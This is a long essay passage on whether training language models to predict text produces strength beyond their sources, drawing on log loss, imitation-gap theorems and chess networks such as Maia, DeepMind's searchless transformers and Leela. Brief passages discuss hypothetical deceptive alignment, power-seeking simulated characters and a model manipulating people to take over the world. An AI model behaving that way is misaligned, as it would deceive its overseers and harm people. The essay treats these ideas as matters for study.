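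Yudkowsky answered that he was arguing against the claim that a system trained on human text can't get smarter than the text. He agreed that GPT's task is not harder than the tasks humans evolved for if both are solved perfectly, and he denied having said it was.

Defenders later restated Yudkowsky's claim in terms of the loss. When a model has just reached roughly human ability, many further changes would still lower its log loss, as the primes, the hashes and the case notes show. In the LessWrong replies to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader put the claim as saying that the task is harder than doing it as well as a human does. A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's confirmed that he meant this.

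On that reading the claim is correct but modest, since, as the same reader noted, it holds for practically any task, including playing chess and calculating the digits of pi. Kulveit said he had disputed only one step in the argument, never its broad conclusion, and he seems right that the sentence about being human adds nothing to the examples. Another reviewer objected that the title is about what GPTs are, while the argument is only about the task developers train them on.

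### A hard task does not make a strong model

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), commented that he expected models to become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he doubted that we can learn much from the difficulty of the task about a model still far from that limit.

His example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. In one sense this game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, since you must break the encryption to play it perfectly. But a system trained on it that wins a third of the time would impress nobody, because anyone can do that by playing at random. Similarly, a model that predicts the moves by giving each a probability of one third has a loss of 1.58 bits per round. Breaking the encryption would reduce that loss to zero, but ordinary training would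 never achieve this.

Hashes behave in the same way. Suppose the hidden text is 128 random bits. A predictor that tried a trillion candidates would find the right one with a probability of about 3 × 10^−27, so its expected loss would stay very close to 128 bits. Training improves a model through many small changes, each of which has to lower the loss a little. There are no such small gains for the hash, and the best a model can do is spread its probabilities evenly.

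Case notes, proofs and chess games are easier to learn to predict, because even a partial understanding of a disease, for example, improves some guesses. Even so, rewarding a model for accuracy may not make it accurate. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Nagarajan and Bachmann, 2024) argues that in certain classes of tasks the usual training, in which the model always sees the real preceding text, can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor. A sceptic in the LessWrong comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected more broadly that nobody has shown that today's kinds of network can ever become near-perfect predictors, given realistic limits on their size and data. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had only denied that imitation imposes a ceiling and had not forecast that models would become that accurate. That seems a fair account of the post, but whether they will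 has to be settled by experiment.

Christiano also asked how much of a model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. You could ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, or you could ask it to predict what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step, and use that person's conclusion. If the second way gives better answers, then much of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human reasoning, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. He thought the second way was more useful for most economically important tasks, although models also know things about news stories that people don't. A model that relies on copied reasoning would get its strength from the people who wrote the text, and it could fall well short of them wherever they left out the decisive steps.

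dxu and habryka, in *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, discussed what this means for the order in which abilities arrive. dxu asked whether a model would have to reach human-level intelligence internally before its output successfully mirrored human output. habryka strongly expected that it would develop many vastly superhuman abilities, such as remembering far more facts than any person. That is a more uneven picture than the copying argument suggests, since a model could be far ahead of its writers in memory and still go wrong where they would not.

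Chess shows another way that rewarding prediction can fail to produce strong play. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the user titotal imagined a powerful model trained only on human games. To predict Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player for over a decade, it would need a brilliant understanding of chess, but it would be learning to play as humans do. He thought the chess program Stockfish would easily beat it, because all of Stockfish's computation goes into finding good moves. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the training games named the winner first, a good enough predictor might play superhuman chess when told that its side would win. titotal could not rule that out, but he still regarded it as pattern matching on human games.

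Both have a point. Log loss rewards the ability to identify a better move than Carlsen's, insofar as this helps predict whether he will find it, but gives no credit for playing the better move. A model could in principle be better than Carlsen at evaluating moves and still reproduce his mistakes when asked to continue his games.

### Strength without the goal

The copying argument concerns only ability. You would need Deep Blue's strength to predict its moves, but you would not need to want it to win. Its opponent, who has the best reason to predict its moves, wants it to lose.

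A good predictor does have to take account of the agent's goal. Bob could learn nothing from Alice's left turn if he didn't know that she wanted cheese. But he can know this without liking cheese himself. Similarly, a model may represent a writer's goals in detail without being disposed to pursue them.

We also can't infer a model's goal from its training task. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the process that shapes a mind differs from what the mind thinks about. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet people don't solve equations by thinking about sex, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for having children. A model trained to predict tokens therefore need not have prediction as its goal. By the same reasoning, its training doesn't guarantee that its goals will be harmless.

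The LessWrong sceptic tried to derive such a guarantee from the prediction task itself. If a model became extraordinarily good at predicting human text and then wrote something designed to manipulate people and take over the world, that would be a prediction error, because none of the people it learned to predict would have written it. A reader replied that this assumes the trained system does what its developers trained it to do. The sceptic accepted that nobody can guarantee this, and claimed only that it isn't obvious there would be a problem.

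However, the gap between ability and goal narrows once somebody acts on the predictions. If you play the moves you expect from Deep Blue, you will win games, whether or not you wanted to. Likewise, a model that continues a determined person's text will tend to produce text that serves that person's aims. The post *Simulators*, by janus, describes this as running a character. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* suggests that a model trained to predict agents who seek power could end up valuing power for its own sake. The copying argument neither supports this nor rules it out.

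Developers now train models on more than prediction, and one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post remarked in 2024 that the question of a model trained only on human text was becoming academic. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) describes a later stage of training in which the model makes its own attempts at a task, and the tokens in an attempt become more likely if it earned a high reward. This stage scores the result directly. If a model comes to pursue results, this stage may be the cause, and an argument about predicting writers does little to explain it.

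### What would count against the view

No experiment could refute the copying argument itself, since a system that named every move of a stronger player would thereby be able to play as strongly. Evidence can test the looser claim that people draw from it, which is that prediction and strength rise together. That claim has consequences that could turn out false:

- Among models trained on the same strong players, those with lower log loss should also play better as greedy players. Some loss will always remain, because the players themselves vary. A model that got close to that minimum and still played far worse than the people it predicted would be strong evidence against the view.
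- Models should keep getting better at predicting text after they have matched the writers' abilities. If extra data and larger networks stopped helping at about that level, the reward that Yudkowsky describes would exist on paper only.
- A weak model should do worst on the steps that took the agent the most calculation. If a network that does no look-ahead predicts those steps as well as the easy ones, then predicting them doesn't require the agent's way of finding them.
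- Yampolskiy's rule of thumb implies that a fixed predictor should do worse as the agents it predicts get stronger. If the predictor found masters as easy to predict as beginners, or easier, the rule would be wrong, though his proof about exact prediction would be unaffected.

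## The view that a weaker predictor learns to spread its probabilities

On the second view, a limited model that cannot find the agent's move will learn to divide its probability among the moves it cannot tell apart. Training scores the model's probabilities and does not require it to name the move. The copying argument may be sound, but it concerns a predictor that is always right, and a model trained with log loss need not be. Training pushes the model towards the best probabilities it can reach, and it can reach those while remaining far weaker than the agent.

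As in the ten-decision game, overstating your confidence only raises your loss. Suppose a strong player has four moves that look equally good to you and plays each a quarter of the time. Giving each move 25% results in a loss of 2 bits per move, while giving one move 100% makes your loss infinite the first time you are wrong.

### The lowest loss a limited predictor can reach

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this idea a formal definition. They start with a family of predictors, V, which contains every prediction rule that someone with limited computing power could use. If the predictor sees X and has to predict Y, the lowest loss within its reach is

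H_V(Y|X) = the minimum, over all rules f in V, of the average of −log f[X](Y),

where f[X](Y) is the probability that rule f, after seeing X, gives to what actually happened. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary entropy.

If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, the ordinary entropy of its move given the position is zero. Among predictors too small to do the program's calculation, the lowest loss might still be 2 bits, and no further fact about the board would reduce it. Xu and colleagues make the same point with an encrypted message. By the ordinary measure, it carries as much information as the plain text, but it gives a reader with limited time almost none.

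The definition gives a floor on the loss, which a trained model may not reach. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) treats ordinary log-loss training as finding the best rule in the family, but *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that training a neural network may not find it. The floor also doesn't determine how a particular system behaves. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems for which the same perfect predictor is available in principle, although one classifies everything correctly and the other is wrong half the time.

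*Logical Induction* (2016) gives a reason to think that spreading probabilities over a question can be reasonable even when calculation could settle it. It presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Where the truth of a series of statements looks random to the algorithm, it learns to use a statistical summary. We would do the same with a remote digit of pi, giving each of the ten digits 10% even though the answer is already determined. But the algorithm also learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it has the resources to check the individual cases. A limited predictor should therefore spread its probabilities only over what remains uncertain after it has learned every pattern it can, which may be much less than it first appears.

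### What the goal is worth

Knowing what the agent wants helps a weak predictor a lot. Suppose a chess position has 35 legal moves. Someone who knows only the rules can do no better than spread the probability evenly, which gives a loss of log₂ 35, or about 5.1 bits. Someone who also knows that the player wants to win can rule out moves that lose at once, such as those that leave the queen where a pawn can take it or allow checkmate on the next turn. If four plausible moves remain, spreading the probability evenly over them reduces the loss to 2 bits.

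| What the predictor can do | Moves left | Bits per move | Bits over forty moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rules | 35 | 5.1 | 205 |
| Also knows the goal and sees immediate losses | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Also does the agent's calculation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are illustrative and treat the remaining moves as equally likely. Under these assumptions, knowing the agent's goal removes about 125 of the 205 bits of uncertainty. The predictor only has to check that a move doesn't obviously defeat the goal, without reconstructing the agent's reasoning. To choose among the four remaining moves, it would have to work out which one leads to a win, perhaps a dozen moves later, which requires the same kind of calculation the agent does.

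The 3.1 bits saved per move depend on both the predictor's knowledge of the goal and its ability. A beginner who knows the aim is checkmate but doesn't notice when a queen is under attack can rule out very few moves. An experienced player who wrongly believes that the champion is trying to lose to a child will notice every blunder and assign it a high probability. In the terms Xu and colleagues use, the same knowledge can save one family of predictors 3 bits and another almost none.

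Ruling moves out completely would be a mistake, though, because strong players sometimes sacrifice a queen. Suppose they play one of the 31 implausible moves 3% of the time. A predictor that gave those moves zero probability would suffer an infinite loss at the first sacrifice. One that divides 3% evenly among them loses about 2.3 bits per move on average, and about 10 bits on each sacrifice. Knowing the player's goal therefore lets a predictor lower the probability of some moves but not rule them out, and the sacrifices that a weak predictor considers unlikely are often the moves that give the stronger player its advantage.

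Game records don't include the players' goals, so a model has to infer them. Arbital suggests that if you can compactly describe the consequences of an agent's past actions, you can guess that those consequences are its goal and expect its future actions to have similar ones. You can also predict a good deal without knowing the final goal. Someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried power efficiently without knowing what the machine was for. A chess model can likewise learn that good players bring their pieces out early and shelter the king before the model represents checkmate as the goal of the game.

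Figures from real games are close to those in the illustration. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a model that predicts the moves of people on the online chess site Lichess from the position and the two players' ratings. Its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits, averaged 4.07. That is about 2 bits, the same as choosing among about four equally likely moves. The best of the earlier Maia models averaged 4.67, or 2.2 bits. All the models were generally better at predicting good moves than bad ones, which fits the idea that a shared goal makes players easier to predict. But the agreement with my four moves is partly luck. The same person won't always play the same move in the same position, so some of Maia-2's 2 bits come from human variety that no amount of calculation would remove.

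### Portraying an agent without matching it

In *Simulators*, janus calls a model a simulator if it is trained only to predict. Like a law of physics, it gives the probabilities of what comes next from the current state. The things it simulates are simulacra, such as a character in a story or a chess player whose game the model is continuing. Goals and beliefs belong to the simulacra. Similarly, when a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, although physics governs every movement of the student's pen. The question of whether a language model is an agent is therefore ambiguous, since it could be about the simulator or one of its simulacra.

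janus infers from this what the post calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal and at any level of skill up to a limit set by the model's own power. There is no lower limit, because a strong predictor can also simulate a weak agent. The thesis implies that a weak model asked to continue one of Kasparov's chess games will produce a character with Kasparov's goal, and perhaps his favourite openings, but with the model's skill.

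The skill a model shows may be lower still. In a summary of janus's argument on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a user who asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then got a better one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. At first the model was continuing a text in which somebody asks a question, and nothing in that text called for a clever reply. A single bad answer therefore reflects the character the model is playing and doesn't put an upper limit on the model's ability.

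janus also notes a contrast with agents that maximize something. When the evidence doesn't settle the next word, log loss leads a model to give out probabilities, while a maximizer isn't supposed to behave more randomly because it is unsure. In the ten-decision game, the greedy player behaves like a maximizer with limited knowledge, and the sampled player behaves like a simulator.

However, janus does not support the modest forecast. In a post about the limit of this kind of training, janus argues that a model can outperform the best demonstrator in its data, because it can learn the regularities behind all the demonstrations together. One example is the Decision Transformer, which learned from random behaviour and could then produce behaviour much better than random. The thesis is only that the model's power bounds that of its characters, which leaves open how much power prediction will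 produce.

### The imitation gap

There is a theorem about what happens when a learner copies an expert who knows more. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, consider a teacher who sees the whole state of the world and a student who sees only part of it. Several different states may then look the same to the student. They prove that if the student can represent any behaviour that depends on what it sees, training it to minimize log loss makes it copy the teacher's average:

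student's probabilities after seeing o = average of the teacher's probabilities over all the states that look like o.

This happens for the same reason that 99% was the best forecast for the coin that lands heads 99% of the time. If the teacher goes left in half of the states that look like o to the student, the student's best forecast is 50%, and a student that acts on its forecast goes left half the time. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) restates this result and adds that the student can end up worse than it needed to be. The gap between the student and the teacher disappears if the student can see everything that the teacher's choice depends on, which is the condition that *RAIL* (2026) gives.

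A simple game shows how much worse. There are four doors. One pays 1 and each of the others costs 2, and you can also stay out, which pays 0. The expert knows which door pays and always opens it. The imitator has watched thousands of rounds but can't see what the expert sees, and the paying door changes at random. Its lowest possible loss is 2 bits, which it reaches by giving each door 25%. Acting on those probabilities, it earns

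0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−2) = −1.25 per round.

The imitator would do better by staying out, but no demonstration shows that choice, because the expert never had a reason to make it. Staying out half the time would cut the imitator's average losses to 0.625 per round but raise its log loss from 2 bits to 3. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the imitator already predicts the expert as well as anything with its view could.

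In the version that Weihs and colleagues use, one door has a code and pays 1 to anybody who enters it correctly. One of the other doors pays 2, and the rest cost 2. The expert ignores the coded door and opens the door that pays 2, so an imitator picks among the uncoded doors at random. With four doors in all, that earns −0.67 on average, while a player who learned the code would earn 1. In their experiment, imitation alone scored −0.59, training on reward alone scored 0, and their own method scored 1. Their method trains an extra copy of the student purely by imitation. Where that copy can't reproduce the expert's choices, the method reduces the weight on imitation and lets the student learn from reward instead.

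The lighthouse example is closer to ordinary life, because the student could find out what it doesn't know. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor, and its goal is at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, but the student can see only one step ahead. The student's sensible plan is to pick a direction, walk until it sees the end, and turn back if the goal isn't there. A student that imitates the teacher instead steps left or right with equal probability until it sees an end, because the teacher never searches and so gives it no search to copy. If each end is ten steps away, the sensible plan takes 19 steps on average and imitation takes 91. In a two-dimensional version, students did nearly as well as possible when their teachers saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when the teachers saw even a little further, though the widest gaps did not always produce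 the worst students.

### From missing information to missing computation

In chess, the expert and the imitator see the same board, so Weihs and colleagues' theorem implies no gap between them if the imitator can represent any behaviour that depends on the position. A limited network can't, so applying the theorem to a weak chess predictor is an analogy. Xu and colleagues' definition does cover missing computation, but it gives only the lowest loss the predictor can reach and doesn't imply that the predictor will average over anything.

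In some cases the analogy is nearly exact. Suppose a sign above the four doors shows the product of two large primes, and the remainder on dividing the smaller prime by five gives the number of the right door. The expert can factor the product. Now nothing is hidden, because the sign determines the answer, but an imitator that can't factor still gives each door 25%, has a loss of 2 bits and earns −1.25. Chess is similar for a predictor that reduces each position to a short description, such as "open position, knight under attack, king exposed", and bases its probabilities on the description alone. It will average the champion's moves over all positions with the same description.

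But real networks learn their descriptions, so the two cases differ over time. If the expert has a private source of information, the imitator will never have access to it, however large the model becomes. If the imitator only lacks computation, a larger network or more time to compute may let it split one description into two that call for different moves. The doors with the factoring sign and the hashes are extreme cases, and chess positions seem to lie in between.

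### When copying is worse than a modest plan

In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano makes a related argument about machines that act. He considers a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and does it. He finds the idea more sensible than it first looks. For instance, if people are bad at controlling robots by hand, they could use AI help to produce the demonstrations that the copycat learns from. The copycat is appealing because it would be safe. It would never do anything you wouldn't do, so you could be confident that it wouldn't plot to take over the world unless you would.

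No realistic machine can copy a person exactly. Christiano imagines someone teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and the other 5% of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks only if it takes 10 seconds, but it can knock them over the way the person does. By many natural measures, the best imitation is to fail every time, because that makes the robot as likely as possible to do the same thing as the person and as hard as possible to tell apart from them. The person teaching it wants a slow success, which they have never demonstrated.

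How far this applies to predictors depends on the direction in which you measure the difference. If you score the robot's behaviour by how probable it would be for the person, always failing gets a penalty of log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, while a slow success gets an infinite penalty because the person never does it. Log loss instead scores the model by the probability it gave to what the person did. The robot's log loss is infinite whatever it does, since it gives no probability to a 3-second success, so log loss doesn't teach the robot to fail.

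A language model or a chess predictor has a different problem. It can write any word or play any legal move, so it can always start what the expert starts, but it may not be able to finish. Suppose that in a certain position the champion always sacrifices a knight, and that the attack then takes five exact moves. A predictor trained on many such games correctly gives the sacrifice a probability of nearly 100%. If it finds each of the five follow-up moves 70% of the time, and missing any one of them ruins the attack, it wins 0.7^5, or about 17%, of these games. A quiet move would have given it an even game against the same opponent, but the champion never plays that move, so the predictor doesn't learn to play it from the records. Spreading its probabilities keeps its prediction loss low on each of the five moves, but doesn't recover the knight it has already sacrificed.

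The same thing could happen to a model that copies the first line of a clever proof, or to an AI agent that starts an ambitious repair of a large program because expert programmers do. Christiano responds by going back to maximization, either by rewarding outcomes or by having a rater score how well each action carries out the person's intent. He calls this the only response we really understand at present, but he would still like to fix imitation directly because maximization has its own problems.

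### What the view implies about goals

The chess model that narrows 35 moves to 4 can use the fact that a player wants to win without wanting to win itself, just as Bob can know that Alice wants cheese without liking it himself. janus argues that prediction training never treats the model's output as an action and evaluates its consequences. So there seems to be no pressure towards wanting anything, including text that is easier to predict. Alexander gives the example of completing the text of an old manuscript. A person might ring the librarian at Oxford and ask what the manuscript says, but he argues that GPT would not consider this, even if it could explain how to make the call.

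He does see danger in the characters. If developers train a simulator to play a helpful assistant and get a character that wants to help people who don't want help, that character could be dangerous in all the usual ways. He also says a model might simulate a dangerous agent without being asked to, because someone has asked for the best way to do something and the most literal answer is what a ruthless optimizer would do.

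Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six of the stronger arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. These include Christiano's, two of Yudkowsky's, and the argument from deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own goals behaves well in training so that training won't change them.

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* challenges janus's premise that a model's output has no consequences in training. Suppose a model finds an especially clear way to explain a formula. People learn it from the chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training data for the next model. Training on prediction alone then reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation. Over many rounds, this selects for computations that make people's writing more like what those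 computations produce. This falls short of a goal, since the model need not represent its influence. But the physics analogy leaves out this pressure, which grows as models write a larger share of the text on the internet.

### How far more training moves the limit

People who expect training on prediction to produce strong models reply that a weaker model spreads its probabilities because it is weaker, and that developers keep making models larger and training them for longer. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family of predictors never raises the lowest possible loss. As long as more calculation could reduce the remaining loss, a model that does more of it will score better. The limit that the second view describes is real for any given model, but it changes as models improve.

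Maia-2, for example, had a loss about 0.2 bits per move lower than the best earlier Maia model, because of a better design and more data. In a similar comparison of accuracy at predicting the exact move, its developers attributed 73% of the gain to the design and the rest to the data.

This also weakens the reassurance about goals. A spectator can know that a player wants to win without doing any planning. But to remove the last 2 bits by calculation, a model would have to work out which moves win by running something like the champion's own search, aimed at the champion's goal. The model might use this search only for prediction, as janus would expect, but it would then contain a capable planner, and it would be harder to check from outside whether it merely describes other people's goals.

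The two sides disagree about how fast the limit moves, which the theorem does not determine. If each doubling of a model's size removed a tenth of a bit of loss, removing 2 bits would take twenty doublings, or a model about a million times larger. If each doubling instead halved the remaining loss, four doublings would reduce it from 2 bits to an eighth of a bit.

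## The view that strong moves can be learned without search

On the third view, a network can learn the answers that an agent's calculation produces and give them without repeating the calculation. Children who know their times tables do this when they say that seven eights are 56. In chess, almost every game reaches positions that no one has played before, so a network couldn't just memorise answers and would have to learn patterns that carry over to new positions. If it can, then removing a weak predictor's last 2 bits per move takes enough examples of what the champion's search found, rather than running the search itself.

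Researchers call this approach amortized planning, because one large calculation serves many later decisions. "Without search" means only that no program outside the network tries out moves and compares the results. The network takes in a position, passes it through a fixed number of layers and outputs an answer. Something like look-ahead could still happen inside those layers, so a predictor that seems to skip the reasoning may contain a shortened form of it.

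### Learning Stockfish's verdicts

The main evidence comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program. They used only the positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. In each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move and estimated the player's chance of winning after it. This gave 15.3 billion estimates, which a single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce.

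They compared three things that a network could learn from these labels:

- **Action values.** The network sees a position and a move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the winning chance after that move. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the highest.
- **State values.** The network sees only a position and predicts the winning chance there. To play, it scores the positions that its legal moves lead to and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
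- **Behavioural cloning.** The network sees a position and predicts the move that Stockfish rated best. To play, it makes the move it thinks most likely. This is imitation training with Stockfish as the demonstrator and a greedy player at the end.

The action-value networks played best. The table compares them with Stockfish and two programs that learned chess by playing against themselves, DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs. The puzzles are 10,000 positions in which the solver must find every move of a winning line.

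| Player | Searches while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value network, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Action-value network, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Action-value network, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, move network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
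| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were also in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the scores. The largest network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search. But it was still far weaker than its teacher, Stockfish, which was rated 412 points higher. With that gap, Stockfish would be expected to score about 0.91 per game against it.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is the basis for calling it grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People tend to resign lost games, while programs make the network finish them. The two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs are also better at punishing tactical mistakes, and the chess masters who reviewed the network's games found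 that a single blunder in each game could explain most of its losses to programs.

A network can play well without matching its teacher's moves very closely. Ruoss and colleagues tested small networks with 9 million parameters, trained on a tenth of the games. The action-value network chose Stockfish's top move 63.0% of the time and solved 83.3% of puzzles, while the state-value network chose it 58.5% of the time and solved 77.5%. The cloning network chose it nearly as often as the state-value network, 56.7% of the time, but solved only 65.7% of puzzles. Move accuracy counts every disagreement the same, whether the network picked a move that was almost as good or one that lost the game.

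Each position yields only one best move but about thirty action values, so the action-value network had more training examples. When all three networks learned from the same number of examples, the two that learned values were about equally strong. Both still rated roughly 250 points above the cloning network, which gives an expected score of 0.81 per game against it. Ruoss and colleagues think that cloning discards information, since the label is only the best move and doesn't indicate whether the next best was nearly as good or lost immediately. They suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap, but they did not try it.

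This matters for predictors of competent people, because game records and human text are much more like cloning data. They contain the step somebody took, but no grades for the steps that person rejected. The DeepMind result is strongest where a teacher graded every option, which few demonstrators do.

### What the compressed player gets wrong

The network evaluates each position without any record of earlier moves. It therefore cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which lets the opponent claim a draw, so Ruoss and colleagues added a check for this. The network also has trouble finishing won games. Its training labels gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, so it rates a mate in three and a mate in five the same. It may start on one and switch to the other on its next move, and in a long game this can lead to a draw or even a loss. To prevent this,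 the researchers had their player use Stockfish whenever its five best moves all had an estimated winning chance above 99%, so its Lichess rating reflects a small amount of search.

A network without search also plays worse in positions unlike those in its training data. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting places, the small network's rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539. In one game of ordinary chess, the large network strongly favoured taking a knight with its rook and rated its own side ahead, while Stockfish preferred another move and rated the other side ahead. One move later, the network's evaluation matched Stockfish's. The masters also agreed with Stockfish, so looking one move further would apparently have corrected the error.

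Later work has narrowed some of these gaps. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same kind of Stockfish labels but changed the loss to penalise near misses in the predicted winning chance less than large errors. Its largest network matched AlphaZero with search on puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues adopted this loss for the networks in the table. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, aimed for playing strength instead of copying a given program. Its networks beat DeepMind's at a similar size with less computation, because their design suits the chessboard. One could recognise a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down, and found the only move that led to it.

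*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a searchless network, trained on labels from the newer Stockfish 17, on unfamiliar positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examined BT4, a later Leela network. Playing without search, BT4 won all five of its games against a person rated above 2100. On its own, this is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, since a player only 200 points stronger than the opponent would win five in a row about a quarter of the time, leaving draws aside. The earlier networks' puzzle results and ratings are stronger evidence.

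It is unclear how these networks find their moves. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer could carry out successive steps of a calculation in successive layers. In their tests on small networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with two layers solved 55% of puzzles and those with 16 layers solved 81%, but those with 32 layers did no better. The deeper networks may be looking ahead internally, or they may simply be recognising more complicated patterns.

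### Looking for look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* by examining a network's internal calculations. They ran Leela's policy network, which gives a probability to each legal move, without search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters.

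Jenner and colleagues' version of Leela learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela model, not from human games. In Leela's method, a program plays against itself and runs a search before each move. The search visits promising moves more often, and training pushes the network's probabilities towards each move's share of the visits. Their version is therefore an unusual example of amortized planning, because the network guiding the searches it learned from was much like itself.

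The network keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and each layer updates them. The researchers reasoned that if the network looks ahead, it should store information about future moves in the activations for the squares those moves involve.

In their leading example, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network picks the knight move because of the checkmate that follows, the activations on h4 should matter to its choice, although the knight never goes there.

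They tested this by activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note how likely it thinks the right move is.
2. Change one small thing on the board, such as adding or removing a pawn, so that the network no longer favours that move.
3. Run the network on the changed board and save its activations.
4. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations of a single square with the saved ones.
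5. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

The researchers kept only changes that had a large effect on Leela and little effect on a much weaker network. This was meant to exclude changes detectable with a simple rule of thumb. They also kept only puzzles that the weak network failed and Leela solved, which reduced about 900,000 puzzles to 22,500.

Replacing the activations on the third move's destination square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which is enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Log odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most damaging other square in each puzzle, leaving out the square they had changed and the first move's destination. Replacing the activations on that square reduced the log odds by only 0.55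 on average.

Information about the third move also seemed to help the network choose the first. Transformers pass information between squares through attention heads, each of which sets a strength for 4,096 connections, one for every pair of squares. In one head late in the network, cutting only the connection from the third move's destination to the first move's destination lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads connected squares according to how particular pieces move. Blocking these heads from carrying information about the third move's consequences lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions.

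Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that predicts a fact from a larger model's activations. It predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe was not computing the answer itself.

A probe alone would show only that the information is present. The patching and the cut connections show that the network uses it, and together they are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. But Jenner and colleagues chose only difficult puzzles that had one clear solution and that Leela solved. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the square of the first move. The researchers also did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which is a large part of what people usually mean by search, and they could not explain exactly how the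 look-ahead works.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Cruz (2025) extended these tests in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible lines. Its look-ahead varies a great deal from one position to another. Together with the earlier work, these findings make the network look more like a limited search than a table of good moves, at least in tactical positions.

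Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) raised a challenge in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They switched off what the later layers add to see which move the same network would have chosen after each layer. Its tournament rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1117 after the twelfth and 2268 at the end. But in thousands of hard puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer and the network then chose a different one.

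They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and still found signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker. A probe could recover the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that the network solved. Apparently the look-ahead worked, but something later in the network overrode its result.

Most forgotten solutions looked risky. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. The last layers gave more weight to keeping the king safe and reducing the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to those threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. However, the network also failed 129 puzzles that it had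 solved before, so caution had helped on some puzzles.

To check whether Leela's training would have rewarded the wrong moves, the researchers then took the forgotten puzzles and ran the search that produces its training labels. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the solution, but positions like these had probably never come up. The network had learned a habit that works in ordinary games and applied it to puzzles where it fails.

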